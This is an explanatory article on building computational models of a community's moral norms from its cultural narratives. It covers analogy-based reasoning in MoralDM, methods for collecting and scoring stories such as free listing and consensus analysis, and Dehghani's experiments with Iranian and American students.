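# Building computational models of moral norms from cultural narratives

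## Stories as a source of moral norms

A computational model of moral norms is a program that reproduces how a particular community judges right and wrong. Many models of decision making maximise a quantity, and some follow a list of rules. A smaller number are built from stories. Researchers collect stories that a community tells to show how people should act, translate them into logic, and have the program judge a new situation by how closely it resembles a stored story. In the best-documented case, computer scientists and psychologists at Northwestern University in Illinois tested such a model on three stories from Iran.

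One of the three stories is about Pourya Vali, a champion traditionally identified with a fourteenth-century wrestler and Sufi poet. On the morning before a match against a young athlete from another province, he goes to a mosque and finds the athlete's mother praying that her son will win and buy a house with the prize money. Pourya Vali thinks that the young man needs the money more than he does, and that a defeat would break the old woman's heart. Although nobody has ever known him to lose, he loses this match on purpose.

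In *The Role of Cultural Narratives in Moral Decision Making* (2009), Dehghani, Sachdeva and colleagues presented students in Iran with a story about Ali, the best table-tennis player in his city. Outside the stadium before a match, Ali overhears his opponent's mother praying that her son will win and use the prize money to get married. When asked whether Ali should win or lose, most of the students said he should lose. A model of their norms must reach the same answer, preferably by similar reasoning.

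### The basic terms

A moral norm is a community's shared standard of what one ought or ought not to do. A cultural narrative is a story widely known in a community and used to show how one should act. This definition excludes forgotten parables and popular films that nobody cites as a guide to conduct. In *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making*, Dehghani (2009) takes the message of the wrestler's story to be that a person in a position of power helps someone in need by giving up his own status.

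People refuse to trade off some things, whatever the gain. Psychologists call these protected values, though some sources say "sacred values". The standard illustration is a famine scenario that Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron published in 1999. A food convoy is on its way to one refugee camp, and diverting it to a larger camp would save 1,000 people, but 100 in the first camp would die. According to Dehghani, 63 per cent of participants would not divert it. A protected value works more like a ban on certain acts than an infinite weight on life. Baron and his colleague Mark Spranca pointed out that anyone who gave life infinite weight would spend everything they had on saving lives and neglect all else, which people do not do.

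Dehghani identifies the protected value in the wrestler's story as the help that the strong give to the needy. It cannot be fame, since Pourya Vali gives his up. In one retelling, Dehghani disrupts this value by swapping the roles, so that Ali becomes the unknown challenger and the mother prays that her famous son will keep his status as the best wrestler in the world.

To compare stories in this way, a program needs a formal representation of each one, written as logical statements about entities, events, causes, beliefs and intentions. The statements for the wrestler's story include that Pourya Vali is a wrestler, that he believes the athlete needs the money more than he does, and that his losing would help the athlete buy a house. The program reasons from a stored story, called the base, about a new situation, called the target. Here the base is Pourya Vali's match and the target is Ali's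 situation.

Base and target can resemble each other in two ways. Surface similarity is likeness in characters, objects and settings. Structural similarity is likeness in relations, such as who causes what, for whom and with what intention. The two matches differ a good deal on the surface, in setting (stadium and mosque) and in sport (table tennis and wrestling). They are structurally close because in both, a champion can give a needier opponent the money for a start in life by losing, but damages his own standing by doing so.

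### How a story bears on a new case

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed that analogy aligns two descriptions by their shared relations. Her theory, structure mapping, distinguishes attributes, which describe one object ("x is large"), from relations, which connect two or more ("x collides with y"). Some relations connect whole statements, as when one collision causes another. When people draw an analogy, they drop the attributes, try to keep the relations, and prefer relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. In her comparison of the atom to the solar system, the sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but only the difference in mass carries over to the nucleus and its electrons, because mass is connected to attraction and orbit in a single system and heat is not.

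Applied to the two matches, the theory gives these correspondences:

| Base | Target |
|---|---|
| Pourya Vali, champion wrestler | Ali, champion table-tennis player |
| the young athlete | Ali's opponent |
| the mother praying in a mosque | the mother praying outside the stadium |
| the prize would buy a house | the prize would pay for a marriage |
| Pourya Vali loses on purpose | (nothing yet) |

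The last row shows the reasoning step, which produces a candidate inference. This is a statement that is true of the base and is projected onto the target because the statements connected to it match those in the target. In this example, the candidate inference is that Ali loses on purpose.

By itself, that inference is about what Ali does, not what he ought to do. Gentner's rules depend only on the form of the statements, not their content, so they would carry over a cruel precedent as readily as a kind one. The "ought" has to come from elsewhere, and in the Northwestern encoding it comes from an explicit statement, attached to the wrestler's story, that what he intends has high moral value.

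Structure mapping suits moral cases because a small change in the relations within a story can reverse the verdict, while large changes to the setting and objects leave it unchanged. If the mother asked for the prize money so that her son could buy her expensive new clothes, the story would still have the wrestlers, the mosque and the prayer, but the sacrifice would serve a luxury and the reason for losing would be much weaker. The table-tennis version changes nearly all the objects but keeps the reason for losing.

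Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, give a starker pair of cases from experiments by the psychologists Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich. A bomb in a restaurant is about to kill nine guests. In one version, somebody can throw it onto the patio, where it will kill one person. In the other, somebody can throw one guest onto the bomb, which will kill that guest and spare the nine. Participants generally accepted the first act and rejected the second, although the numbers are the same. Blass and Forbus explain the difference by the principle of double effect, which permits harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm but not as the means of preventing it. They add that later findings have cast doubt on the principle. The two cases share most of their structure but differ in one causal relation, whether the death is a side effect of the rescue or the means of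 it. The cases would be indistinguishable in a representation that recorded only one death and nine rescues.

Jurists faced the same difficulty long before programmers did. Dehghani draws attention to *qiyas*, the method by which Islamic law extends a ruling to a case that the texts do not cover. For example, the Qur'an forbids wine. A jurist considering nabidh, a drink made from dates, finds that wine is forbidden because it intoxicates, and forbids nabidh because it intoxicates too. Physical likeness alone is not enough to extend a ruling. The parallel concerns method rather than Iranian practice, since the Twelver Shia jurists whose school prevails in Iran have traditionally rejected *qiyas*.

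### Why stories and not rules

A programmer could write down the norm "the strong should help the needy" without using the wrestler's story. Several hypotheses support using the story, but the modelling work has not tested any of them directly.

Dehghani and colleagues suggest that narrative is the best way to learn about rare situations. Few people will ever have to decide whether to throw a match for an opponent's sake, so a child who had to wait for the occasion would not learn the norm. This is plausible, but their experiments examine how people apply stories they already know, not how they learned the norm.

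Blass and Forbus argue for using stories because firm rules can be brittle and can contradict one another, yet people still make consistent moral decisions. In Ali's match, for example, he would have to lose to follow "help those in need" and try to win to follow "compete honestly". Pourya Vali's story shows which rule gives way. But stories can also conflict, since a community that admires Pourya Vali may also have tales about athletes who never cheat. Blass and Forbus's system also still relies on hand-written rules. Before it compares any cases, it uses them to work out whether a choice involves a protected value and whether a harm is a means or a side effect.

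*Interactive Learning and Analogical Chaining for Moral and Commonsense Reasoning* (Blass, 2016) makes the related argument that norms are hard to encode explicitly because they vary among people and depend on common sense. Dehghani gave the famine scenario to 270 people in Iran, and 79 per cent of those who held life to be a protected value chose to divert the convoy. Many explained that it was justified to sacrifice a smaller group for a larger one. A rule that fitted the earlier participants therefore failed for the Iranian participants who held that value. But Dehghani repaired his model by adding a rule about sacrifice, without using a story. Rules can evidently express a cultural difference once somebody has found it, and stories might offer a way to find it.

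The oldest argument is that communities have always taught morals through stories. Dehghani cites the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that a society can be understood only through its stock of stories, and contrasts him with the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who saw moral growth as the development of abstract principles valid in every culture. The sharpest objection comes from Darcia Narvaez and her colleagues. In 1999 they had third-graders, fifth-graders and university students read four moral stories and then pick out other stories with the same theme. The younger children picked the right stories less often, even after the researchers controlled for reading comprehension. Narvaez concluded that stories cannot teach children morals they fail to extract.

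Dehghani replies that young children match all kinds of things by surface features and shift to relations as their knowledge grows, so a child who has heard a tale many times may grasp its moral later. This explains the data, but it also implies that hearing the tale is not enough. The dispute makes it hard to accept Blass and Forbus's statement that there is scientific consensus that people acquire their moral rules from culture. In the same sentence, they cite Kohlberg for the claim that learning proceeds in stages, but according to Dehghani, Kohlberg's followers deny that cultural narratives play an important role.

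### From Macbeth to MoralDM

Programs reasoned from stories well before anyone asked them moral questions. Around 1980, Patrick Winston, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a theory of precedents, and the system in *Learning and Reasoning by Analogy* used knowledge about *Macbeth* to answer questions about *Hamlet*. Winston (1982) extended this work in *Learning New Principles from Precedents and Exercises*. A set of university lecture notes, *Learning by Explaining Experience*, describes one of the exercises. The program has to explain why a weak nobleman with a greedy wife is likely to want to be king, but not judge whether he ought to want it. It matches the couple to the Macbeths, transfers the explanation, and turns the result into an if-then rule.

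MoralDM, the Northwestern model, applied the method to moral choices. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes how the program combines moral rules with analogy to cases it has already solved. Those cases were dilemmas from psychology experiments, like the one about the convoy, and the rules prevailed when the two disagreed. The Iranian studies of 2009 added cultural narratives, and in Dehghani's dissertation of the same year a sufficiently close precedent could override the rules. That override determines the recommendation for Ali. The program has no rule about throwing matches, so its rule-based half recommends winning, which benefits Ali most, and only the stored story gives it a reason to recommend losing.

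In 2015 Blass and Forbus extended MoralDM to merge similar cases into a generalisation that stresses what they have in common. They cite learning from cultural narratives as a motive, but the eight cases they used were laboratory dilemmas, like one about a bomb in a restaurant. Blass's 2016 proposal focused on the norms of an individual user rather than those of a culture.

### The procedure and its two risks

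Put together, this work implies a sequence of steps, though no single project has carried one set of stories through all of them.

1. Ask members of a community which moral stories they know, and record the versions in circulation.
2. Give people new dilemmas, such as Ali's, to find out whether they reason from those stories.
3. Rewrite each story in simplified English, a restricted vocabulary and grammar that a parser (a program that analyses sentences) can handle, and convert the result into a formal representation. The stored stories form the case library.
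4. Compare a new situation with the library and draw candidate inferences from the closest match.
5. Where several stories share a structure, extract the norm they have in common.
6. Check the program's verdicts against those of people in the community.
7. Decide which of the learned norms should have authority over what a machine does.

The seventh step does not follow from the sixth, because a community's judgement can be wrong even if a model reproduces it exactly. In the supplement to their paper, Blass and Forbus want machines to follow their owners' norms, but they immediately make an exception for criminals and psychopaths, so somebody has to decide whose norms count.

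Two things can go wrong at almost every step. The first is that the collected stories, versions and respondents may not be representative of the community being modelled. The Iranians who judged Ali's case were under nineteen on average, and all were either students at the University of Tehran or preparing for college. A program that matches their judgments perfectly may still predict their grandparents' judgments poorly. Parents also usually pass on the wrestler's tale by word of mouth, so each child may know a slightly different version.

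The second is a loss of translation fidelity, which is how much of a story's morally relevant content survives each change of language or notation, with nothing added. The wrestler's story went from Persian into English, then into simplified English, then into logic. The simplified version omits the full English text's mention that Pourya Vali was known never to lose, which makes his sacrifice look smaller. It also adds a sentence saying that his defeat would help the young athlete buy a house. The full text leaves readers to infer this connection, and the comparison with Ali depends on it.

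## Collecting a culture's stories

Before collecting stories, researchers have to decide whose norms the model should reproduce. A model of "Iranian norms" could represent the students who judged Ali's match, their grandparents, Sunni Baluch villagers in the south-east, or families who moved to Los Angeles after the 1979 revolution. These groups know different stories, and they may draw different lessons from the ones they share.

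Researchers also have to choose which period's norms to model, since a norm can lapse while its story stays in print. The stories must also be relevant to the cases the model will judge. Tales about sacrifice are useful for judging a wrestler who deliberately loses a match, but they offer very little guidance on whether a doctor should hide a bad prognosis.

These decisions come first because choosing a source of stories otherwise makes them by default. An online survey reaches only people who are online. A school reader contains what a ministry wanted children to admire at the time. An ethnography describes a community as one visitor understood it, often decades ago.

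### Asking people for their stories

Dehghani found his Iranian stories through an internet survey, in which he asked 199 Iranians to list the top ten cultural and moral stories they could think of. He then compiled the ones they mentioned most often, leaving out religious and political stories. The list included the stories of the wrestler, of a boy named Hossein who blew himself up under an Iraqi tank during the Iran–Iraq war, and of a farmer who set fire to his clothes to warn a train of fallen rocks on the line.

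The advantage of this procedure is that members of the community nominate the stories. An outsider working from a library might well have chosen the tragedy of Rostam and Sohrab from the national epic and never heard of the farmer's story.

The exclusion is harder to defend, though there were practical reasons for it. Questions about religion and politics can be delicate in Iran, and an answer that echoes a religious story might come from doctrine rather than from the story. But Dehghani describes holy texts as collections of moral stories, and he quotes a Qur'anic verse that describes the book's contents as narratives. For Twelver Shia, probably the best-known story of sacrifice is the death of Husayn, the Prophet's grandson, at Karbala in 680, which communities mourn every year. A model without Karbala might still reach the right verdict about Ali, because the wrestler's story supports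 the same verdict, but many of the people it represents would not give that reason. On other matters, such as when to resist an unjust ruler, the exclusion may have removed the most relevant stories.

The exclusion also limits what the pilot can show about Iran. Every story left on the list praised sacrifice, and Dehghani takes this as a sign of how prominent the idea is in Iranian culture. That may be correct, but the list doesn't show whether the discarded stories were also about sacrifice or about something else, such as justice, patience or hospitality.

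The line between the two kinds of story is also hard to draw. Hossein's story was accepted as non-political, although he died fighting a foreign army and the Islamic Republic has celebrated him as a national hero ever since. The wrestler's story was accepted as non-religious, although its turning point is a prayer in a mosque. A collector who wants to exclude a category needs a written rule and two people who apply it independently. Labeling the stories in that category and keeping them in the case library would be better still, because the model could then be run with and without them.

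Even the wording of the question that the 199 people answered is uncertain. In the dissertation it concerns "cultural and moral stories", but Dehghani and colleagues report in their paper that they asked for "cultural and religious moral stories". If the second wording is accurate, respondents used some of their ten places for religious stories that the researchers later discarded, and the secular stories came only from the remaining places.

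The collection is also small, with only three stories. In the later questionnaire study, one version of Ali's dilemma reminded many students of other tales, mainly one about another wrestler and one about a running match. Both tales praise sacrifice, and a model that lacks them cannot reproduce how those students reached their answers.

### Which stories come to mind first

Anthropologists call this kind of question free listing, and they have used it for about half a century to study everything from wildflowers to the things that people think gods dislike. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane (2017), in *AnthroTools*, explain how to score the lists. The order matters as well as the content, because people tend to name first what comes to mind most easily. If somebody lists *n* stories and a given story is in place *k*, its salience for that person is

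(*n* + 1 − *k*) / *n*.

When a person lists four stories, the first scores 1, and the others score 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. A story the person leaves out scores 0. A story's average score over everyone in the sample is its Smith's *S*, which is high only if many people list the story early.

In an invented community of ten people, eight live in a town and two in a valley, and each person lists four stories. Six of the townspeople put a story about a wrestler first and two put it second, so its scores add up to 7.5 (six scores of 1 and two of 0.75). The two valley residents don't list it, and both start with a story about a shared well that nobody in the town lists. The table gives Smith's *S* for each group and for everyone together, leaving out stories that only one person named.

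| Story | Town (8 people) | Valley (2 people) | Pooled (10 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrestler | 0.94 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The honest judge | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| The borrowed mule | 0.38 | 0 | 0.30 |
| The shared well | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

A researcher who keeps only the three stories with the highest pooled scores will drop the one about the well, although it is the first story that anyone in the valley thinks of. If a fifth of the population lives in the valley, a sample with two valley residents in ten is proportionate, but pooling still excludes the story. A larger sample with the same proportions would give the same result.

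The remedy is to compute the index separately for each group. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane's free software does so by sex, religion, age or place, and Thompson and Zhang, in *Comparative cultural salience*, describe procedures for comparing the results between groups. A sample can only be split by traits that were recorded, so the collector has to guess beforehand which divisions might matter and ask about them.

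*S* is also uncertain when groups are small. Major-Smith and Purzycki (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty around Free-list Cultural Salience Scores*, point out that most free-list research relies on single figures with no margin of error. One of their remedies is bootstrapping, in which a program draws many new samples at random from the people already in the data, recalculates *S* each time and measures how much it varies. This would help with the town but not with the valley, where both people gave the same answer and every new sample would again yield 1.00. The only remedy there is to interview more people, and deliberately oversampling the valley is worthwhile even though it makes the pooled sample less proportional.

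Researchers also have to decide when two entries refer to the same story. If a respondent lists "Pourya Vali" and, further down, "the champion who lost on purpose", counting both would inflate the story's score. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane's software lets the researcher keep only the earliest mention or take the average. A respondent who lists thirty stories can also distort the scores, and the software can rescale them to correct for that.

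Even a careful score measures how readily a story comes to mind, not how much authority it has. A television series can temporarily put a story at the top of people's lists, so a second question is useful, such as when the respondent last heard someone use the story to make a point about how to behave.

### Is there one culture to model?

Two halves of a town might both list Pourya Vali first, even though one half admires his generosity and the other thinks he cheated the crowd. Free listing would not detect this disagreement, but a separate method, cultural consensus analysis, can.

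Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, designed cultural consensus analysis for an ethnographer who knows neither the answers to the questions nor which informants are well informed. The ethnographer asks everyone the same closed questions, then uses the pattern of agreement to estimate the answers and how much each informant knows. The University of Manchester's teaching page *Cultural consensus analysis* compares this to losing the answer key to a test and recovering it from the answers of the people who know most. For the wrestler's story, the questions might be whether he was right to lose, whether he wronged the spectators, and whether he should have lost if the money had been for expensive clothes.

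The model assumes that each person knows the community's answer with some probability *p*, called competence, and otherwise guesses. Two people give the same answer either because both know it or by luck. With *L* possible answers, luck produces a match one time in *L*. If *M* is the share of questions on which persons 1 and 2 agree, then

*M* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁*p*₂) / *L*,

and rearranging this gives

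*p*₁*p*₂ = (*LM* − 1) / (*L* − 1).

Suppose that Mina, Reza and Sara answer a long series of yes-or-no questions, so that *L* is 2. Mina and Reza agree on 86 per cent of them, Mina and Sara on 81.5 per cent, and Reza and Sara on 78 per cent. From these figures, the formula gives products of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, and the only competences that fit are 0.9 for Mina, 0.8 for Reza and 0.7 for Sara. The program can then work out the answer key. If Mina says yes to a question and the other two say no, and neither answer was likelier beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives "no" a probability of about 73 per cent, because Mina's higher competence doesn't outweigh the agreement of two fairly reliable people. With more than three respondents, there are more equations than unknowns, so the program finds the closest fit.

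Researchers use the closeness of that fit to test whether people share a single culture. If everyone draws on one answer key, a single competence score for each person accounts for most of the agreement. A second pattern of agreement remains if town and valley have different keys. A common rule of thumb is to accept a single culture when the main factor is at least three times as large as the next.

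Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane tested this rule on 5,000 simulated surveys, in each of which eight people with a competence of 0.6 answered eight questions with three options each. All the people in a survey belonged to one culture, yet only 1.2 per cent of the surveys passed. Failing the rule is therefore almost no evidence of a divided community in a survey of that size. They suggest that the threshold may have to depend on the numbers of people and questions, and their software lets researchers simulate surveys of the same size as their own. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) offers an alternative to the ratio. Such measures show how much better one can predict the answers with a model than without it.

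Moral questions cause other problems for the method. It assumes that the questions are about equally hard and belong to one domain, but nearly everybody will agree that the wrestler was generous, and far fewer will agree on whether he wronged the crowd. "Competence" is also a poor word for moral matters, because the score only measures how closely a person resembles the shared pattern, so a dissenter scores low however well she knows the story.

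Raising negative competence scores to zero can exclude a minority's norms from the key. In the software's demonstration data, the program did this to one of the eight respondents, whose estimated competence was −0.28. Those data were random, but in a real survey a negative score may belong to somebody who follows different norms, and a competence of zero means that her answers no longer affect the key. A researcher should therefore look at the low scorers before accepting the key. If they agree with one another, they probably have their own key, and the community needs two models.

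### Schoolbooks and folklore archives

Researchers can use written collections instead of interviews. Iranian primary-school textbooks included the farmer's story for decades, so millions of people read it at about the same age and in much the same words. No oral tale has such a well-defined text. But a textbook shows what the authorities wanted children to admire. Pupils can learn a story for a test and never mention it again, and such a story does not meet the definition of a cultural narrative. Iranian state schools also teach in Persian, so a Kurdish or Baluchi tale is unlikely to appear in the textbooks, and any that does will be a translation. It makes sense to treat the textbook stories as candidates and ask adults which ones they still cite.

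Folklore archives reach further back and cover more languages. The standard guide to them is the tale-type index, which Antti Aarne published in 1910, Stith Thompson later enlarged, and Hans-Jörg Uther revised in 2004. It gives each recurring plot a number, so a researcher can look up type 510A and find versions of Cinderella in dozens of languages. Folklorists have complained that the index was based on European collections, that Thompson left out obscene material, and that its titles favour male heroes. Uther's revision addressed some of these complaints, but the coverage is still best for Europe and its neighbours. The index mostly excludes legends about named people, so a search could easily miss Pourya Vali.

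The Russian anthropologist Yuri Berezkin catalogued motifs, which are recurring episodes or images, instead of whole plots. His catalogue records which motifs occur in the traditions of roughly a thousand societies. *Folklore* (2021), by the economists Stelios Michalopoulos and Melanie Meng Xue, used it to study attitudes and found, for example, that communities whose tales more often punish tricksters are more trusting today. This is a correlation across groups, but it suggests that the catalogue contains moral information.

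A motif contains too little detail for a model that reasons from precedents. "A champion loses on purpose" describes both Pourya Vali and an athlete who takes a bribe, because it omits the reason for losing. Motif catalogues are useful for finding stories, but the researcher then has to obtain the full text of each.

### What ethnographers wrote down

Anthropologists have also described norms directly, and two projects have used their descriptions on a large scale. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) examines whether people everywhere approve of seven kinds of cooperation: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. The study used 60 societies from a stratified random sample in the Human Relations Area Files, a digital archive of thousands of ethnographies. Each society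 had at least 1,200 pages of material, some of it by a trained ethnographer who had lived there for more than a year and knew the language.

They collected 3,460 paragraphs, mostly using the archive's own subject headings and keywords. Two of the researchers read them all, and a third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, read the 1,426 that seemed relevant. They found 962 moral judgements of cooperative behaviour, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a show of dominance.

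The result is less decisive than it looks, because the instructions allowed coders to count the mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval. Such English phrases imply approval whether or not the villagers felt it. A low count of societies also doesn't show that a norm is absent. The coders found approval of dividing disputed resources in only 15 per cent of societies, but they also found much praise for sharing, which they could not classify because the texts did not make clear who was sharing with whom.

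A list of approved values does not settle a case like Ali's, where two of them conflict, and this is the greater difficulty for somebody building a model from stories. Apart from the case of Chuuk, Curry and colleagues found only 18 passages about such conflicts, half of them between helping one's family and helping one's group. The ethnographers presented these as conflicts without treating either value as bad.

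In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the work to all 256 societies in the archive by replacing most of the reading with word counts. They and five colleagues, all with doctorates, listed English words and phrases for keeping or violating each of the seven norms, then expanded the lists using WordNet, a database of related English words. Two of the authors removed absurd additions, such as terms for male genitalia, which WordNet had linked to "member". Alfano, Cheong and Curry report that comparing the resulting counts with the earlier hand-coding supports the word lists.

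With the dictionary, researchers can cover many societies quickly and measure degrees of emphasis, but they are measuring the English vocabulary of ethnographers. A word count would also detect little of the moral in the story of Pourya Vali, because the story can be told without "generous", "brave" or any other moral term, and counting words discards the relations that carry the moral.

The archive is also old. The sources that Curry and colleagues used appeared between 1704 and 2009, and half had been published by 1967. *Ethnoscientific expertise and knowledge specialisation in 55 traditional cultures*, a study of experts in small-scale societies, drew on the same archive. Its sample represents what ethnographers wrote about expertise, which depended on what caught their attention, so a practice missing from the record may still have existed. The same caveat applies to norms. A modeller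 can use the archive to find gaps in a story library, such as a lack of stories about property from a region where ethnographers repeatedly describe property norms.

### Proverbs, taboos and films

Proverbs are short, plentiful and openly prescriptive, but they don't describe a situation, so a program has nothing to align with a new case. *Domestic ecologies of gender*, a 2026 analysis of sixty Saudi proverbs about women from the Saudi National Encyclopedia, reports other limits. Archived proverbs show what people could say but not how often they said it, the curators may have favoured some perspectives, and translation can lose nuance. Proverbs may be most useful as labels, because a proverb quoted with a story shows which lesson the teller takes from it.

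Lists of taboos are similar. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* uses AI to derive general moral categories from lists of acts said to bring divine punishment. The lists come from Mesopotamia, Egypt, Israel and more recent ethnography. The study was motivated by a suspicion that current theories miss some of the moral concerns of non-Western societies. Such lists could reveal kinds of wrongdoing that are missing from a collector's stories. But they are religious, so a filter like the one in the Iranian pilot would remove them all.

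Films may have taken over part of the role of folk tales in some places. When Dehghani gave American versions of Ali's dilemma to 48 students at Northwestern, only four were reminded of any story, and two of those four named popular films. This is far too little evidence to show that Americans reason from films, but it suggests that a collector who asks Americans for "traditional stories" will miss some of the stories they have in mind. A collector can establish a film's date and exact version, but should still ask whether anybody cites it as a guide to conduct.

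### Sampling faults and their remedies

Collectors and editors shape what survives. In the 1812 first edition of the Grimms' tales, the queen who wants Snow White dead is her own mother, but in the 1819 edition she is a stepmother. A model built on the later text would have no example of a murderous mother, because an editor had removed her for the sake of decency. Researchers can correct for this by finding the earliest recorded version, comparing collections by different people, and asking living tellers which version they know.

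Collectors often miss the stories of women and minorities. A male collector who visits a coffee house will hear what men tell one another, and an archive of sayings about women may contain few sayings by women. It helps to use interviewers whom women will talk to, ask questions in the respondent's first language, and oversample small groups. Reporting results separately for each group also helps, since a pooled score can undo the benefit of careful recruitment.

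Versions of an oral tale can differ in their moral content. One family may tell the wrestler's story with a house at stake, while another may say that the young man would lose his post if he lost the match. Merging the two produces a text that nobody tells. A library should store each version separately, link them, and count the tale once per respondent when measuring salience.

A different fault arises in comparisons between societies. If ten neighbouring peoples tell the same story because they learned it from one another, that is not ten independent pieces of evidence that human beings value what it teaches. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1889. The sample of 60 societies that Curry and colleagues used was designed to reduce it. Alfano and colleagues added 196 societies from outside that sample, so their study covers more societies but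 loses some independence between them. Within one community, the borrowing does no harm. If everybody in Tehran learned the farmer's story from the same schoolbook, that is a good reason to include it in a model of Tehran.

Collectors may not have the right to use a story. Some Indigenous communities allow only certain people to tell certain stories, or tell them only in one season, and an archived recording doesn't prove that the storyteller agreed to its use in software. Collectors should ask both the storyteller and the community for permission, explain that a program will draw conclusions from the story, and respect a refusal. The model's documentation should list the gaps that refusals leave, because users may otherwise assume that the culture lacks a norm when the collection only lacks the story.

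### The record to keep for each story

Most of these faults can be fixed later if the collector recorded enough at the start. The invented entry below shows the minimum to record.

| Field | Entry | What it allows later |
|---|---|---|
| Teller | woman, 61, retired teacher, Tabriz | scores by sex, age and region |
| Date | told in 2026, first heard about 1972 | separating current norms from remembered ones |
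| Language | Azerbaijani, with the teller's own Persian translation | checking the translation against the original |
| Version | prize would buy a house; mother prays in a mosque | keeping variants apart |
| Audience | her grandson, before a school match | knowing whom the lesson addresses |
| Use | to persuade him that kindness matters more than winning | confirming that the story guides conduct |

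The last field is the most useful, and archives lack it most often. If the same woman told the story only to explain the name of a local sports hall, it would be history, and a model should not treat it as a precedent. The collector should also file the exact wording of the question, the permission the teller gave, and a list of the stories the project discarded, with the reason for each.

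## Testing which stories people reason from

A well-made list shows which stories people remember and cite, but not whether they use those stories to make decisions. A student could put the story of the wrestler Pourya Vali at the top of her list and then decide Ali's case by thinking about who needs the money instead. A program that used the story would reach her answer for a different reason, and it would fail to match her answers in cases where the two reasons support different decisions.

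Dehghani tried to test this with three experiments, one for each Iranian story, on students in Iran and the United States. These experiments are still the most direct evidence that people apply cultural narratives to new moral dilemmas by analogy, but they support a narrower conclusion than he drew.

### The procedure

The experimenters never showed anyone the story under test. Participants who had just read about Pourya Vali would have noticed the likeness to Ali and probably followed it, which would only have shown that people can use a precedent when somebody hands them one. Dehghani relied on the story already being in memory. The procedure had six steps:

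1. Take a story that nearly everyone in the community knows.
2. Write a dilemma with the same kind of choice, and leave out the decision.
3. Produce four variants. The surface variant changes the characters, objects and setting, the structure variant changes the morally relevant relations, the combined variant changes both, and the value variant changes the role of the protected value.
4. Give each participant one variant at random, and ask what the main character should do.
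5. Ask which story, if any, the dilemma brings to mind, and what the similarities and differences are.
6. Repeat the procedure with people who do not know the story.

For the wrestler's story, the variants were as follows.

| Variant | Sport and place of prayer | What the mother prays for | Ali's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | table tennis, outside a stadium | prize money so that her son can marry | champion |
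| Structure | wrestling, in a mosque | a prize that will buy her expensive new clothes | champion |
| Combined | table tennis, outside a stadium | a prize that will buy her expensive new clothes | champion |
| Value | wrestling, in a mosque | that her famous son will keep his status | challenger |

Participants chose between winning the match and the sacrificial option, losing it to make the old woman happy. Dehghani calls winning the "utilitarian" choice, meaning the best one for Ali himself, so "self-interested" is a clearer label.

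Structure mapping predicts that Iranians will carry the wrestler's decision over to Ali in the surface variant, which keeps the relations that made the wrestler's sacrifice admirable. Fewer Iranians should do so in the other variants, which each break one of those relations. Americans don't know the wrestler's story, so their answers should not depend on the variant.

The predictions about memory were less precise. In laboratory studies, surface similarity usually determines which earlier story comes to mind, and structural similarity determines what people infer from it. But experts in a subject and people who have compared several examples also recall cases by their structure. Dehghani thought Iranians might resemble these experts, because they had heard the tales many times in different versions.

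For the Iranians, he counted a reminding only if the participant named the original story, while for the Americans he counted any story, including a film. He classed shared attributes as surface similarities and shared relations as structural ones, and he classed differences the same way.

### The boy soldier and the farmer

In the second story, Hossein sees a column of Iraqi tanks that will destroy part of the city unless somebody stops it. He can run to his commander or stop a tank by dying under it. The surface variant moves the scene to the Bosnian war and replaces the tanks with buses full of enemy soldiers. In the structure variant, the commander could order other units to attack, which makes the boy's death less necessary. The combined variant makes both changes. In the value variant, the boy is a Serb and the buses are Bosnian, so he would be dying to stop Muslims instead of defending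 them.

In the third story, the farmer can either run to the station or risk his life to signal to the train. In the surface variant, a man with a torch tries to stop a bus from reaching a collapsed bridge. The structure variant makes two changes. The station manager could reroute the train, and the man who stands in its way will become famous and may win a cash prize. Dehghani left out a value variant to concentrate on how the other three differed.

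### What the students chose

The Iranian group had 364 students aged 17 to 41, though most were about 18. The comparison group was 48 Northwestern undergraduates, also about 18 or 19 on average. The Northwestern students read English versions with some of the names, sports and places changed, so Ali became a swimmer called John or a tennis player called Matt or Andrew. The table shows the percentage of each group that made the sacrificial choice.

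| Story and group | Surface | Structure | Combined | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrestler, Iranians | 83 | 65 | 82 | 68 |
| Wrestler, Americans | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Boy soldier, Iranians | 50 | 32 | 45 | 30 |
| Boy soldier, Americans | 33 | 17 | 25 | 22 |
| Farmer, Iranians | 83 | 56 | 47 | – |
| Farmer, Americans | 46 | 37 | 48 | – |

In all three stories, Iranians recommended sacrifice more often in the surface variant than in the structure variant, as the theory predicts. The value variants had about the same effect as the structure variants. Dehghani takes this to mean that a protected value is part of a story's structure, so changing its role damages the analogy.

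The combined variants of the first two stories contain the structural change, so they should have scored as low as the structure variants, but they scored almost as high as the surface variants. The combined variant of the farmer story did score low.

### What came to mind

This table shows the percentage of Iranians who named the original story.

| Story | Surface | Structure | Combined | Value |
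|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrestler | 66 | 56 | 51 | 43 |
| Boy soldier | 93 | 82 | 77 | 90 |
| Farmer | 88 | 98 | 87 | – |

These are high rates for a story that the questionnaire never mentioned. Dehghani and colleagues attribute them to the stories' importance in Iran and their constant repetition. Hossein's picture has appeared on an Iranian banknote.

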